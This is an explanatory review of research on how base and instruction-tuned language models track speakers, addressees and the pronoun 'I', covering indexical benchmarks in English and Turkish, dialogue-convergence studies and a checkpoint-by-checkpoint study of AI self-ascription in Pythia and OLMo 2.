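# How language models represent speaker and addressee, and when they begin to follow instructions

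## Background: text prediction, speakers, addressees and chat formats

A large language model is a neural network that, given a piece of text, assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers train a chat assistant in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text from books, web pages, code and archives, and the result is a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further, mostly on dialogues and on people's judgements of its answers. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests and uses "I" for itself. Researchers study what the base model already represents about who is talking to whom, and what post-training adds.

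### The training objective

Write a text as a series of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, all the tokens that come before $x_t$ as $c_t$, and the network's adjustable weights as $\theta$. Pretraining changes the weights so as to lower this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid c_t)$$

The actual next token adds about 0.7 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. Training repeats this over a very large amount of text, such as the four trillion tokens used for OLMo 2, an open model that *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) follows through its training.

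The formula contains tokens and weights, but no term for the writer, the intended reader, or anyone addressed within the text. It applies in the same way to a line that begins "Could you please" and a line of computer code.

The model can still learn about speakers. Predicting the next line of a play is much easier if the model keeps track of which character is speaking and whom the last speech was addressed to, so representing speakers and addressees can lower the loss. But these speakers and addressees are in the text, and nothing in the loss makes the model one of them.

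### One prompt, four kinds of document

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" to explain what a base model has to learn before it can follow instructions. A human reader sees that somebody wants a recipe, but for a base model the prompt is the start of a document, and what comes next depends on the kind of document.

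| Likely continuation | Document that makes it likely | Whose words they are |
|---|---|---|
| "Give me a recipe for cake." | A list of sample requests | The person who made the first request |
| "Look at the pinned post, somebody put up her aunt's version last week." | A thread on a cooking forum | Another member of the forum |
| "was the first thing Marta said when she came through the door." | A short story | A narrator |
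| "Beat six egg yolks with the sugar, then fold in the mascarpone." | A question-and-answer page | The one who got the request |

The cake line is from Hewitt and colleagues, and the other three are made up for illustration. Only the last row shows instruction-following. The forum member replies, as an addressee would, but doesn't give a recipe. A recipe can also appear without an addressee, since "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" could be a food blog headline.

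One way to set this out is to treat the kind of document, $d$, as something the prompt $x$ leaves open. The probability of a continuation $y$ is then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_d p(d \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, d)$$

This sum describes the probabilities, but the network may not compute them this way. Suppose lists account for half of the probability, forum threads for 30%, and stories and recipe pages for 10% each. Sampling from the model would give a recipe about one time in ten. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, would probably give the list every time.

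In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* showed how its base model GPT-3 responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced more requests, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, then relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI at the time, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model guesses at a pattern, as if the prompt were text on a random webpage.

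The prompt can also establish in advance what kind of document the model is continuing. Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24*, preceded a request for a synonym of "bright" with a short introduction describing a transcript in which a very intelligent bot always answers a human usefully. Four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.56 billion parameters, produced empty turns, repetition or strings of question marks. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a much newer base model with 600 million parameters, filled the bot's turn with a sentence about "brightness" and "illumination", which was a poor synonym but a recognisable attempt at an answer. The model then wrote the user's next question too, as one would expect from a system that continues the whole transcript rather than only the bot's turns.

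This was one prompt with greedy decoding, so it illustrates the point but isn't a measurement. Thomas guesses that the difference comes from the newer model's larger and better pretraining data. Hewitt and colleagues warn that developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining. A model labeled "base" may therefore have been trained on examples of chatbot behavior, which complicates almost every experiment on base models.

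### The reply, the AI and the "I"

When a model does produce a recipe, this does not show that it took the request as addressed to itself. There are three separate questions: whether the model writes the reply that the addressee would give, whether it writes that reply as an AI, and whether the "I" in the reply refers to the system that produces the text.

A reply that begins "I make mine the way my grandmother did in Treviso" is the addressee's reply, and the addressee is a human being. A reply that begins "I'm an AI, so I have never tasted it, but here is a good one" contains an AI self-ascription, a first-person statement in which the speaker says that it is an AI. Such a statement doesn't settle whether "I" refers to the language model. A base model can write a scene from a novel in which Marta asks her kitchen robot for the recipe and the robot answers that it is an artificial intelligence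 and has no tongue. The speaker is then an AI, but it is the robot in the novel, not the language model. Experiments on actual models give different results for the three questions, so evidence on one can't be used as evidence on another.

### Perry's shopper

Philosophers call "I" and "you" indexicals, words whose reference depends on who uses them, to whom and when. Perry (1997) explains in *Indexicals and Demonstratives* that "I" designates whoever utters it.

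The standard example of why this matters comes from John Perry's 1979 paper *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*. Perry follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him that he is making a mess. The trail gets thicker with each lap. Finally Perry realises that he is the shopper he is trying to catch, and stops to straighten the sack in his own cart.

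Perry believed from the beginning that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. This belief was true and was about Perry himself, but it didn't make him stop. He lacked the belief that he would express as "I am making a mess". The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would explain why he stopped, but only if he also believed that he was John Perry. In a variant of the story, Perry sees his own reflection in a pair of mirrors and takes it for the shopper he is looking for. He points at the reflection, truly says "He is making a mess", and speeds up instead of stopping.

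The man looking at the mirror lacks self-location, which means identifying oneself as the one a description or pronoun picks out. A language model could likewise contain much accurate information about chatbots, or even about the model that bears its name, without identifying itself as the subject of that information.

In Perry's case, the evidence of the shopper's new belief is a change in what he is ready to say and a change in what he does. Perry counts readiness to utter the sentence as one sign of the belief state "at least for articulate sincere adults". A language model has learned to produce "I" sentences from a vast number of other people's, so its readiness to produce one is much weaker evidence than a person's, and a change in its behaviour is the better thing to look for.

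Philosophers dispute how much the example proves. Millikan (1990), in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, objects that acting on a thing does not in general require tracking one's relation to it, which is what an indexical expresses. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, replies that many critics misread him. He claimed that the indexical is essential to the explanation that the sentence gives, not that the thinker needs an inner word for "I". Someone who sees a mug and reaches for it uses information about where he is without using such a word. If that is right, whether the word "I" is represented inside a model would not settle whether the model locates itself.

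Language models also make it harder to say who the speaker is. Šekrst requires that the first person in a report refer to the system producing it, and argues that base models fail this test. But Šekrst also grants that one might take the "I" in an assistant's message to refer to the deployed system, whatever else the message says. If that view were extended to everything a model generates, the line about the grandmother in Treviso would count as a false statement by a computer program, whereas most readers would see it as a line written for a human character.

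"The system" is itself an ambiguous term. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) lists several things a model's "I" could refer to: the trained network in the abstract, the running process that generated the word, all the copies that process is serving at once or just one of them, and the single conversation. An assistant that says its "I" is still learning must mean something that outlasts the conversation, while one that denies having said something in another window must mean something narrower. Shanahan sees no need to choose one meaning, because usage can shift between them. An experiment on reference does have to choose, because otherwise it is unclear which of these its result is about.

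### Stages of post-training

The usual first stage is supervised fine-tuning. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, collected replies that human labelers had written as demonstrations, and trained GPT-3 on them. For the tiramisu prompt, a labeler would simply write a good recipe. Hewitt and colleagues write the loss for one example as

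$$-\log p_\theta(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction})$$

This is also next-token prediction, but the loss is summed only over the tokens of the response, so the model is not trained to predict the request. The objective still has no term for an addressee. Whatever the model learns about being asked and answering comes from the choice of training text.

In the next stage, labelers rank several outputs for the same prompt, for example placing a full recipe above one that leaves out the coffee. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. This is the first stage in which the training objective depends on a reader's judgment, but that reader is the labeler, who judges the finished answer from outside the conversation. Direct preference optimisation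 trains on the preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Some developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

Instruction tuning has a large effect on a model's behavior but uses far less data than pretraining. Šekrst puts OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning at around 0.6 billion tokens, over six thousand times fewer than the four trillion used in pretraining. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Because the training procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, OpenAI suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. If so, much of what an instruction-tuned model does with a request may already be present in the base model, where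 the right prompt or a small intervention could bring it out.

### What a chat template adds

A user of a chat assistant sees separate messages, but the network receives a single sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, whose software many researchers use to run open models, stresses that every model of this type continues a sequence, with or without chat training. A chat template is the fixed format that turns the messages into that sequence, using role tags to mark the role behind each message.

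In the template that Hewitt and colleagues use, the running example starts with a special token for the beginning of the sequence, followed by a marker that opens the user's turn. The next line is the user's message, "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". The prepared text ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then generates one token at a time until it produces the special token for the end of the sequence.

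The marker for the assistant's turn removes most of the doubt about what kind of document the model is continuing, because an answer always followed it in the fine-tuning data. Without the marker, the model could just as well continue the user's message. The bare and templated prompts word the request identically, so any difference in how the model handles them comes from the format.

Chat templates differ between models. Hugging Face describes a template for a Mistral model that marks the start and end of the user's messages but not the assistant's. OpenAI's documented format for its gpt-oss models has separate system and developer messages, which carry settings and instructions from whoever deploys the model. Experimenters therefore have to represent "the assistant role" with a different string of tokens in each model, and that string may never have appeared in a base model's training data.

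### Log probabilities, probes and steering vectors

Since a base model may not answer questions, researchers often measure it without asking any. The simplest measure is the log probability the model assigns to a given text. Šekrst runs matched sentences such as "I feel anxious today" and "I run on GPUs today" through a model and compares the average log probability per token. Averaging corrects for length, since token probabilities multiply. At 0.6 per token, a six-token sentence has a probability of about 0.05 and a 200-token recipe has one of about $10^{-44}$.

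A higher score shows only that the model assigns one wording a higher probability than another, not that it would produce that wording, let alone that the sentence is true of the model. Human diaries in the training data could be enough to make a sentence about anxiety more likely than one about GPUs. Hewitt and colleagues found that the base model Llama-2-7B gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to some other instruction in 80.4% of pairs, compared with 77.4% for its instruction-tuned version. The base model may still not generate the right response, because text that isn't a response, such as another request, can be more likely than either.

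A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes a text. A researcher collects a layer's activations as a vector $h$ for each of many texts with known labels, such as "request" and "reply", then fits $w$ and $b$ so that the sign of $w \cdot h + b$ predicts the label. If the probe also works on texts outside its training set, the activations contain information that separates the labels in an easily readable form. However, the model may not use that information. The probe may also have learned to detect a property other than the intended one. For example, if every reply in the training set followed an assistant marker, a probe for "reply" could be detecting the marker.

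Steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations can affect its output. The researcher takes a direction $v$, often the average activation on one set of texts minus the average on another, and replaces the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model generates, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the output changes in the expected way, the direction can influence the behaviour. However, the model may not rely on that direction without steering, and a large enough $\alpha$ can put the network into states that no ordinary text produces.

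Steering also doesn't show that the resulting statements are true. Šekrst raises this objection to an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2026), who built a direction from the difference between responses that claim consciousness and responses that deny it. Adding this direction changed what the models claimed about themselves. On Šekrst's reading, this shows that the claim depends on an internal precursor, but leaves open whether it depends on the state it describes. Similarly, a vector that makes a base model introduce its tiramisu recipe with "As an AI" would show how to produce a statement whose speaker claims to be an AI, but the "I" in that statement might still refer to Marta's robot.

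## Tests of who "I" and "you" refer to within a text

When a robot in a novel says "I", a reader knows that the robot is speaking, and doesn't need to know who or what wrote the novel. Researchers can test whether a language model can also tell who "I" refers to, without asking the model anything about itself.

### Reported speech and quotation

If Stephen says "Adam thinks that I will pass", "I" refers to Stephen. If Stephen says "Adam said, 'I will pass'", "I" refers to Adam. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) gives the rule that covers both sentences, as the philosopher David Kaplan formulated it. "I" refers to "the agent of the context", meaning the speaker. Kaplan called this rule the word's character, and what the word refers to on a given occasion its content. The character of "I" is the same in both of Stephen's sentences, but the content changes because the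 quotation marks replace Stephen's context with Adam's. "You", "here" and "tomorrow" work the same way, referring to the addressee, the place and the following day.

To work out who "I" and "you" refer to, a model has to track who is speaking, to whom, where and when. It has to switch to a different set of these facts when a quotation opens, and switch back when it closes.

The model also has to ignore which referent is more plausible. In "John told Bill that he should get promoted", "he" could be either man, and a reader who knows that John is arrogant will probably choose John. If the sentence has "I" instead of "he", John's arrogance is irrelevant, because "I" is whoever is telling the story.

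### The English benchmark

Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025), in *Un-considering Contextual Information*, built a test in which grammar and plausibility can conflict. In a typical item, Stephen introduces himself and mentions his friend Adam and next week's exams. One version of the story describes Adam as encouraging Stephen in his studies, so a good prediction is likely to be about Stephen. The other describes Adam as a braggart who outperforms everyone. The last sentence is either "Adam says that I will get good grades" or the same claim in quotation marks. The model must choose whether "Adam" or "Stephen" will get good grades, and the right answer depends only on the quotation marks.

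GPT-4o wrote 100 sentences for each of four words, and each sentence appears in all four combinations of story and quotation, which makes 1,600 items. The researchers checked a quarter of them by hand. They tested four chat models from 2024 (GPT-4o itself, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and no base models. The scores may not hold for current models.

| Word | Without quotation marks | With quotation marks |
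|---|---|---|
| "I" | 99% correct on average | GPT-4o and Gemini above 94%, Claude 89%, DeepSeek at most 78% |
| "you" | Gemini 92%, the others lower | Lower for all four models |
| "here" | Models almost always chose the city that the story favoured | From above 37% (GPT-4o) to above 97% (DeepSeek) |
| "tomorrow" | Models gave one answer 83% to 100% of the time, whatever the story | Models mostly gave the same answer |

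The 99% for "I" is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always named the person who introduced himself would get every unquoted item right and every quoted item wrong. The quoted items are therefore more informative. Three of the models did well on those too, but when the story favoured Stephen, DeepSeek correctly chose Adam in only 17% of the quoted items.

For unquoted "here", Oğuz and colleagues report accuracies of over 96% when the story was misleading and under 2% when it was helpful. But they also conclude that the models followed the story, which would produce the opposite pattern, so the figures are probably the rates at which models chose the wrong city. If so, the models got about half of these items right overall. They illustrate the models' mistake with a chatbot that recommends Central Park and the Statue of Liberty to a user in Los Angeles.

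More seriously, the sample labels for "you" and "tomorrow" contradict the researchers' own definitions. In one sample item, Jerry tells Ryan that Dylan, while speaking to Samuel, said that Gregory saw "you" at the conference. Under those definitions "you" is Ryan, but the sample marks "Samuel" as correct. The labels for "tomorrow" are reversed in the same way. This may be only a misprint in the samples, but if the scoring used these labels, the reported accuracies for both words are actually error rates. Whichever labels were used, Claude and Gemini must have got exactly half of the "tomorrow" items right, because they gave the same answer to every one, with or without quotation marks.

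Some of the sentences are also strange. In one, Albert recalls Donald telling him last summer that Carl would have a visa appointment "tomorrow". The correct reading is that the appointment is still to come, but many readers would probably assume that Carl went to it long ago. Oğuz and colleagues give no human scores, so it is hard to say how many of the models' errors people would also make.

The "you" items come closest to involving the model itself, because a chat model receives the passage as a user's message and is arguably the "you" in Jerry's opening, "I will call you Ryan". But that opening links "you" to the name, so even an onlooker could answer "Ryan", just as Perry could describe the shopper with the torn sack before realising that he was that shopper. A perfect score would show that a model tracks the speakers and addressees a text describes, but it wouldn't show self-location.

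### Indexical shift in Turkish

In English, "I" in a report of someone else's words or thoughts refers to that person only inside a quotation. Some other languages, including Amharic, Zazaki, Uyghur, Nez Perce, Japanese and Turkish, allow this without quotation, which linguists call indexical shift. The Turkish sentence "Burak Almanca biliyorum sanıyor" (word for word, "Burak German I-know thinks") can mean that Burak thinks the speaker knows German or that Burak thinks he himself does. Turkish listeners rely on the conversation to tell which meaning the speaker intends. Linguists have tests that distinguish indexical shift from direct quotation.

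Turkish grammar limits the shift to certain clauses. "Biliyorum" is a finite verb, with an ordinary tense ending. If the speaker turns the verb into a noun, as in "Burak Almanca bildiğimi sanıyor" (roughly, "Burak believes in my knowing German"), "I" can only refer to the speaker, even if the conversation strongly suggests Burak. "I", "you" and "tomorrow" can shift in Turkish, but "here" can't. "You" shifts only after the verb "to say", because someone who thinks something has no addressee.

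A year before the English benchmark, Oğuz, Ciftci and Bakman (2024) tested this contrast with 156 items in *Do LLMs Recognize me, When I is not me*. Each sentence has a finite and a nominalised version, and each version appears after each of two stories. In one story Burak has learned ten German words, and in the other he has asked the speaker to translate for some tourists. "Burak" is the right answer only when the finite version follows the first story, and the speaker is the right answer in the other three cases. Each model saw five solved examples and then chose between two names.

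The last row of the table, added here for comparison, gives the score for naming the speaker every time.

| Model | Finite clauses | Nominalised clauses | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 55% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 53% | 57% |
| Cohere Aya | 75% | 76% | 76% |
| Trendyol-LLM | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Turkcell-LLM | 57% | 9% | 33% |
| Always "the speaker" | 50% | 100% | 75% |

Only Aya did better than always giving the same answer would, and only by one point. GPT-4 did well on finite clauses, where the story can legitimately guide the answer, but it also used the story in nominalised clauses, where the story should have no influence. Oğuz and colleagues found that the story significantly affected the answers of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Aya, but that clause type had no significant effect on any model. Turkcell-LLM answered "Burak" almost every time. Only the gender of the names in an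 item significantly affected Trendyol-LLM's answers.

The results for "I" are much better in English than in Turkish. The researchers suggest this is because models see far less Turkish in training and because the Turkish items omit the pronoun, as Turkish speakers often do, so only a verb ending marks the first person.

Trendyol-LLM may be a base model, since the listed checkpoint has "Base" in its name, but the researchers describe it as a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on Turkish and English. It scored no better than guessing, so we can infer little from it about what models learn in pretraining.

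### Agents and patients in pretrained models

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, tested pretraining directly on a related skill, working out who did what to whom. Linguists call the one who acts the "agent" and the one acted upon the "patient". (Kaplan uses "agent of the context" differently, to mean the speaker.) "The dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog" contain the same words, and only the word order shows who did the biting.

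The researchers trained four small models from scratch on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. The largest had 57 million parameters, not counting the vectors that represent each token. They then froze each model's layers, so these could no longer change, and trained a simple linear readout to pick out the words in a sentence that answer a question such as "Who took a walk?" The score, F1, measures the overlap between the words chosen and the correct answer. The trained models scored between 36 and 45, depending on size, while networks with random layers scored between 24 and 26.

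That gap overstates what the layers had learned, because the researchers also let the token vectors change while they trained the readout. When they froze all the token vectors except that of a separator token, the advantage over random layers fell to 3.6 points in the largest model and 2.7 in the next largest. The two smallest models had no reliable advantage. Training the whole network on the role questions raised the largest model's score to 66. This was single-task training, not instruction tuning, but it shows that the model still had a lot to learn after pretraining.

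Griffiths and Musolesi also looked for individual units that respond mainly to agents. Switching these off in the smaller version of GPT-2 lowered the score on agent questions by 9.4 points, while switching off random units had almost no effect. In a GPT-2 model nearly three times the size, the drop was only 0.8 points. The effect also shrank with model size in Pythia, another family of base models, and they infer that larger models spread the information more widely.

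So pretraining alone can teach a model something about who acts on whom, even at a very small scale. But the roles of agent and patient are different from those of speaker and addressee. If Marta tells her robot "You broke the jar", the robot is both the agent and the addressee, while Marta, the speaker, has no role in the event. A model could correctly represent "you" as the one who broke the jar without representing that "you" refers to the robot.

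### Taking over one side of a dialogue

Another way to test a base model is to let it continue a conversation. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) studied linguistic convergence, the tendency of people in conversation to pick up each other's style. The researchers took two-person dialogues from film scripts, radio interviews and DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. They gave each model the first five turns of a dialogue, and it wrote the sixth and every second turn after that in place of the original speaker. The sixteen models were eight sizes of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

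The researchers compared turns by length, function words such as pronouns and articles, shared proper nouns, and the share of words that the earlier turn did not contain. For length and function words, they scored the similarity of two turns with values $a$ and $b$ as

$$1 - \frac{|a-b|}{a+b}$$

A 12-word reply to an 8-word turn scores 0.8, and two turns of equal length score 1. The comparisons were the original human turn and a random turn from the same collection.

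The most useful comparison for the question of who is speaking is between the model's first turn, which is the sixth in the conversation, and each of the five turns before it. The speaker whom the model replaces wrote the second and fourth turns, and that speaker's partner wrote the others. Human speakers resemble their own earlier turns more than their partner's, so the similarity alternates between higher and lower across the five turns. The models' turns showed much the same alternation on most measures, and Blevins and colleagues conclude that the models adapt differently to the speaker they replace and to the other speaker. For proper nouns, however, the models' overlap with the turn just before their own rose sharply above the human level.

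The alternation is only moderate evidence that the models track speakers. Blevins and colleagues show it as curves averaged over model sizes and report no significance test. The prompt also marked the two speakers with user and assistant tags, so a model could match the style of earlier turns with the same tag. In many dialogues, one person asks and the other answers, and an answer will tend to resemble earlier answers in length and function words even if the model represents nothing about the person giving them. The researchers leave open whether models would keep the roles apart in a conversation without an existing speaker to imitate.

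Base and instruction-tuned models differed in how much they repeated from the previous turn. In DailyDialog, about 76% of the words in a human reply did not appear in the previous turn, compared with 66% to 69% for base models and 70% to 76% for instruction-tuned ones, so base models echoed their partner more. Instruction-tuned models repeated more proper nouns, with an overlap of 3.7% to 6.7%, while base models were close to the human figure of 1.5%. The length results are best left aside because the published tables give all sixteen models identical scores for films and radio interviews, which looks like a copying error.

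Blevins and colleagues suspect that pretraining causes the convergence. People adapt to each other for social reasons, but a model is trained on whole documents, often by a single author, and learns that each passage usually sounds like the one before it.

In one example, a hotel guest wants to order breakfast for the next morning, and the clerk asks, "when shall I bring it here?" The 3-billion-parameter base version of Llama wrote the guest's next line, "At 7:30 AM," which is the reply the addressee would give. The prompt had tagged the guest's turns as the assistant's, but the line still reads as the guest's, and nothing in it refers to the language model.

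## Asking Pythia and OLMo 2 "Are you conscious?" throughout training

A model given only a question such as "Are you conscious?" has to supply the speaker who answers, whereas a film script already contains speakers for the model to keep track of. Šekrst asked two base models, Pythia and OLMo 2, this and similar questions at many points in their training and looked at who was speaking in the answers. She wanted to find out whether a machine's statements about its own mind can count as evidence that those statements are true. Her data are also relevant to the narrower question of whom "you" refers to in the prompt and whom "I" refers to in the model's answer.

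### Two training runs and forty test items

The first base model, Pythia-410M, was trained on the Pile, a corpus assembled before chatbot transcripts were common. Šekrst tested it at 34 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from different points in training. The second, the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, was pretrained on more recent data. She tested it at 32 checkpoints, of which 24 cover the four trillion tokens of pretraining and eight come from mid-training, a short phase on more selective data. She also tested a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, but only at two checkpoints.

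The developers of OLMo 2 published a checkpoint after each stage of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, and a final round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which produced the finished Instruct model. Comparing these checkpoints can show at which stage an answer changed.

After a pilot, Šekrst settled on forty test items and kept them unchanged. Twelve measure how the model divides its probability among a few possible next words. Ten are questions, most of them about inner life, such as whether "you" have feelings or are afraid of being shut down. She put each question in five framings and sampled 25 continuations of up to 60 tokens for each combination, or 1,250 per checkpoint. Another ten are sentence triplets, which need only log probabilities and no generated answer. The last eight are chat requests, given only to the post-trained models.

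| Framing | Prompt for the first question | Who is asked |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | "Are you conscious?" between "Q:" and "A:" | Someone unspecified |
| Fiction | "In the story, the chatbot was asked: 'Are you conscious?' It answered:" and an opening quotation mark | The chatbot in the story |
| Quotation | "The sentence 'I am conscious' was generated by" | Nobody |
| Third person | "Asked", the question in indirect form, then "the model" | A model that the text describes from outside |
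| Negated | "You are a system with no inner life whatsoever. Are you conscious?" | A "system" |

In the fiction framing, the quotation marks determine whom "you" refers to, by Kaplan's rule, and a model that answers as a chatbot has only followed the story. The question in the quotation framing is about where a sentence came from and contains no "you". Only the bare and negated framings direct the question to an addressee. These two differ in layout as well as in what the negated one presupposes, though Šekrst treats the presupposition as the only difference. The negated prompt has no "A:" to cue an answer, so a base model could just as well continue it with more description of the system.

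### Who answers in the base models

Only 62 of the 42,500 continuations from Pythia-410M contained an AI self-ascription. Šekrst read all 62 and judged them accidental. The speakers were humans suggested by the framing, such as someone discussing meditation or an interviewee answering a reporter.

OLMo 2 produced more of them. There were none at initialisation or after one billion tokens of training. They had appeared by 147 billion tokens, and from then on there were between 6 and 45 per 1,250 continuations, with no further growth. Of the 765 found in 40,000 continuations, 74% came in the fiction framing, where they made up about 7% of answers, compared with 0.8% under the bare question. Third-person references to an AI, such as "the chatbot replied", were far more common, appearing in 29% of all continuations.

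Šekrst compares the two kinds of reference with a ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{continuations with a first-person AI self-ascription}}{\text{continuations with a third-person reference to an AI}}$$

$\rho$ is 0.008 for Pythia-410M, 0.065 for the OLMo 2 base model over all checkpoints (0.058 at the end of pretraining), and 1.95 for the Instruct model. Over all checkpoints, the OLMo 2 base model wrote about an AI from the outside roughly fifteen times as often as it wrote a declaration in an AI's voice. The Instruct model wrote such declarations about twice as often as outside references.

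Most of this change comes from the numerator, the share of continuations with an AI self-ascription, which rose from 1.8% at the end of pretraining to 33.8% in the Instruct model. Judging from the ratio, third-person references fell from about 31% to about 17%. These levels depend heavily on the prompts, since three of the five framings mention a chatbot, a model or a system. The ratio is useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but it doesn't describe how they write in general.

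The counts come from a search for set phrases, including "I am an AI", "I'm a language model" and "I am just a machine". To use two invented examples, the search would miss the chatbot in the story if it answered, "No, my makers left that out," and would wrongly count a tired factory worker who said, "I am just a machine." Šekrst checked 452 flagged OLMo 2 continuations by hand and found 19 errors, mostly the word "model" used in another sense. A stricter filter had selected those 452, so the error rate among the 765 could differ. Missed cases are the bigger concern, because the finding is that self-ascriptions are rare.

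### Does the "I" refer to the model?

Šekrst's "reference condition" requires that the "I" in a report refer to the system producing it. She finds that in base models the "I" refers to something else entirely, and that a post-trained model's description of itself changes with the framing, so its reports can't all describe the same thing.

This is convincing for most of the base-model answers. In the fiction framing, "I" refers to a chatbot in a story, like Marta's robot, and when the speaker is an interviewee, "I" refers to a human. But it is less clear what these answers show about the model's abilities.

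When the model answered as an interviewee, it wrote the reply of the person who had been asked, so it took the addressee's position but did not identify the addressee as itself. This is good prediction on a corpus like the Pile, where the people who answer such questions are nearly always human. A base model that kept answering "I am a language model" would be giving a high probability to words that almost never follow such questions, and training would correct it. The human answers therefore show what kind of speaker the model predicts. They don't show whether it can identify itself, because a model that could, but had no reason to when predicting web text, would give the same answers.

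Šekrst considers whether base models fail to locate themselves because they aren't competent enough. She argues that the failure should then have shrunk during training, and it didn't. But good prediction would also produce a flat curve, because the mix of human and machine speakers in the text the model reads stays much the same throughout training.

The model may also have stopped improving in other ways. *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the developers' report (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), reports that they had difficulty getting the one-billion-parameter model to benefit from more training tokens, and that after pretraining alone it struggled to do better than guessing on multiple-choice tests. So Šekrst's claim that self-ascription stayed flat while every other capability rose is too strong for this model.

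Her description of a machine that would pass is also hard to apply to a base model. Such a machine would give the same answer in all five framings, step outside a story when asked the question within it, and write diary entries about its own situation. This is reasonable to ask of an assistant, but a base model that stepped outside every story would be bad at predicting stories, so we should expect it to fail the test regardless of what it represents about itself. A change in behaviour like Perry's in the supermarket would be better evidence.

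In 0.8% of OLMo 2's answers to the bare question, roughly sixty over the whole run, the speaker said it was an AI. These prompts had no story with a chatbot in it, so these answers would be the first place to look for an exception. They may well imitate web pages on which people question a chatbot, in which case the "I" is that chatbot.

The other is the effect of describing the addressee. At the end of pretraining, 30% of the bare prompts got an answer that Šekrst's search classed as an assertion, such as "yes" or "I feel". In the negated framing, which says that "you" are a system without an inner life, 2% did. The base model may have used this description of the addressee when it wrote the reply, which would fit the evidence that models track speakers and addressees within a text. But the negated framing also lacks the "A:", which could explain some of the drop, since 42% of its continuations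 fell into none of her classes, compared with 27% for the bare prompts.

Her denial counts also need to be read with care. The search counts any continuation containing the word "no" as a denial unless it also contains a hedge, so a line that begins "No one had ever asked it that" would count. The rates also average over all ten questions, including the control "Are you made of parameters?" A person should answer no to that and a language model yes, so a "no" there means something different from a "no" to "Are you in pain right now?" Šekrst draws no conclusion from the absolute rates in base models.

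### How often the training texts contain the formula

Šekrst had predicted that OLMo 2 would pick up the standard chatbot disclaimer from the web during pretraining. To find out why it didn't, she counted how often phrases occurred per billion tokens in four bodies of text: the Pile, the web-based corpus Dolma v1.7, the instruction mixture for OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning, and the preference mixture for the next stage.

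| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma v1.7 | Instruction mixture | Preference mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "as an AI, I" | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The first phrase never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile and is over nine thousand times as frequent in the instruction mixture as in Dolma. The preference figures cover both preferred and rejected answers, so they don't show that the phrase was preferred.

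The raw counts are much closer than the rates. Dolma contains the phrase 742 times. At that rate, OLMo 2's four trillion tokens of pretraining would have included it about 1,100 times. The instruction mixture contains it 1,737 times, so fine-tuning may not have included many more examples than pretraining did. But the fine-tuning examples came close together, at the end of training, in dialogues where an assistant answers a user. This supports Šekrst's view that what matters is the phrase becoming the normal thing for the answering speaker to write.

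She also counted phrases that report a chatbot's speech, such as "the chatbot said", and found 1,415 cases in Dolma and 138 in the Pile. Dolma is almost seven times larger, so the rate is only about one and a half times as high. This is a weak explanation for why OLMo 2 wrote chatbots that talk and Pythia hardly did. Pythia-410M is also less than half the size of OLMo 2 and read far less text, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

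A more basic problem is that OLMo 2 was not trained on Dolma v1.7. Šekrst says that the corpus is a stand-in and that the rates are approximate. Walsh and colleagues list 3.71 trillion of the 3.90 trillion pretraining tokens as coming from DCLM-Baseline, a different collection of web pages. Only some smaller parts, such as academic papers and Wikipedia, came from Dolma. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), DCLM-Baseline is the top 10% of a larger web collection, as ranked by an automatic classifier. Such a filter could easily raise or lower the share of pages with chatbot text. The choice of corpus can also affect what a model learns. In a controlled comparison, *OLMoE* (2024) found that training on the mix that OLMo 2 later reused gave clearly better results on three benchmarks than training on Dolma v1.7.

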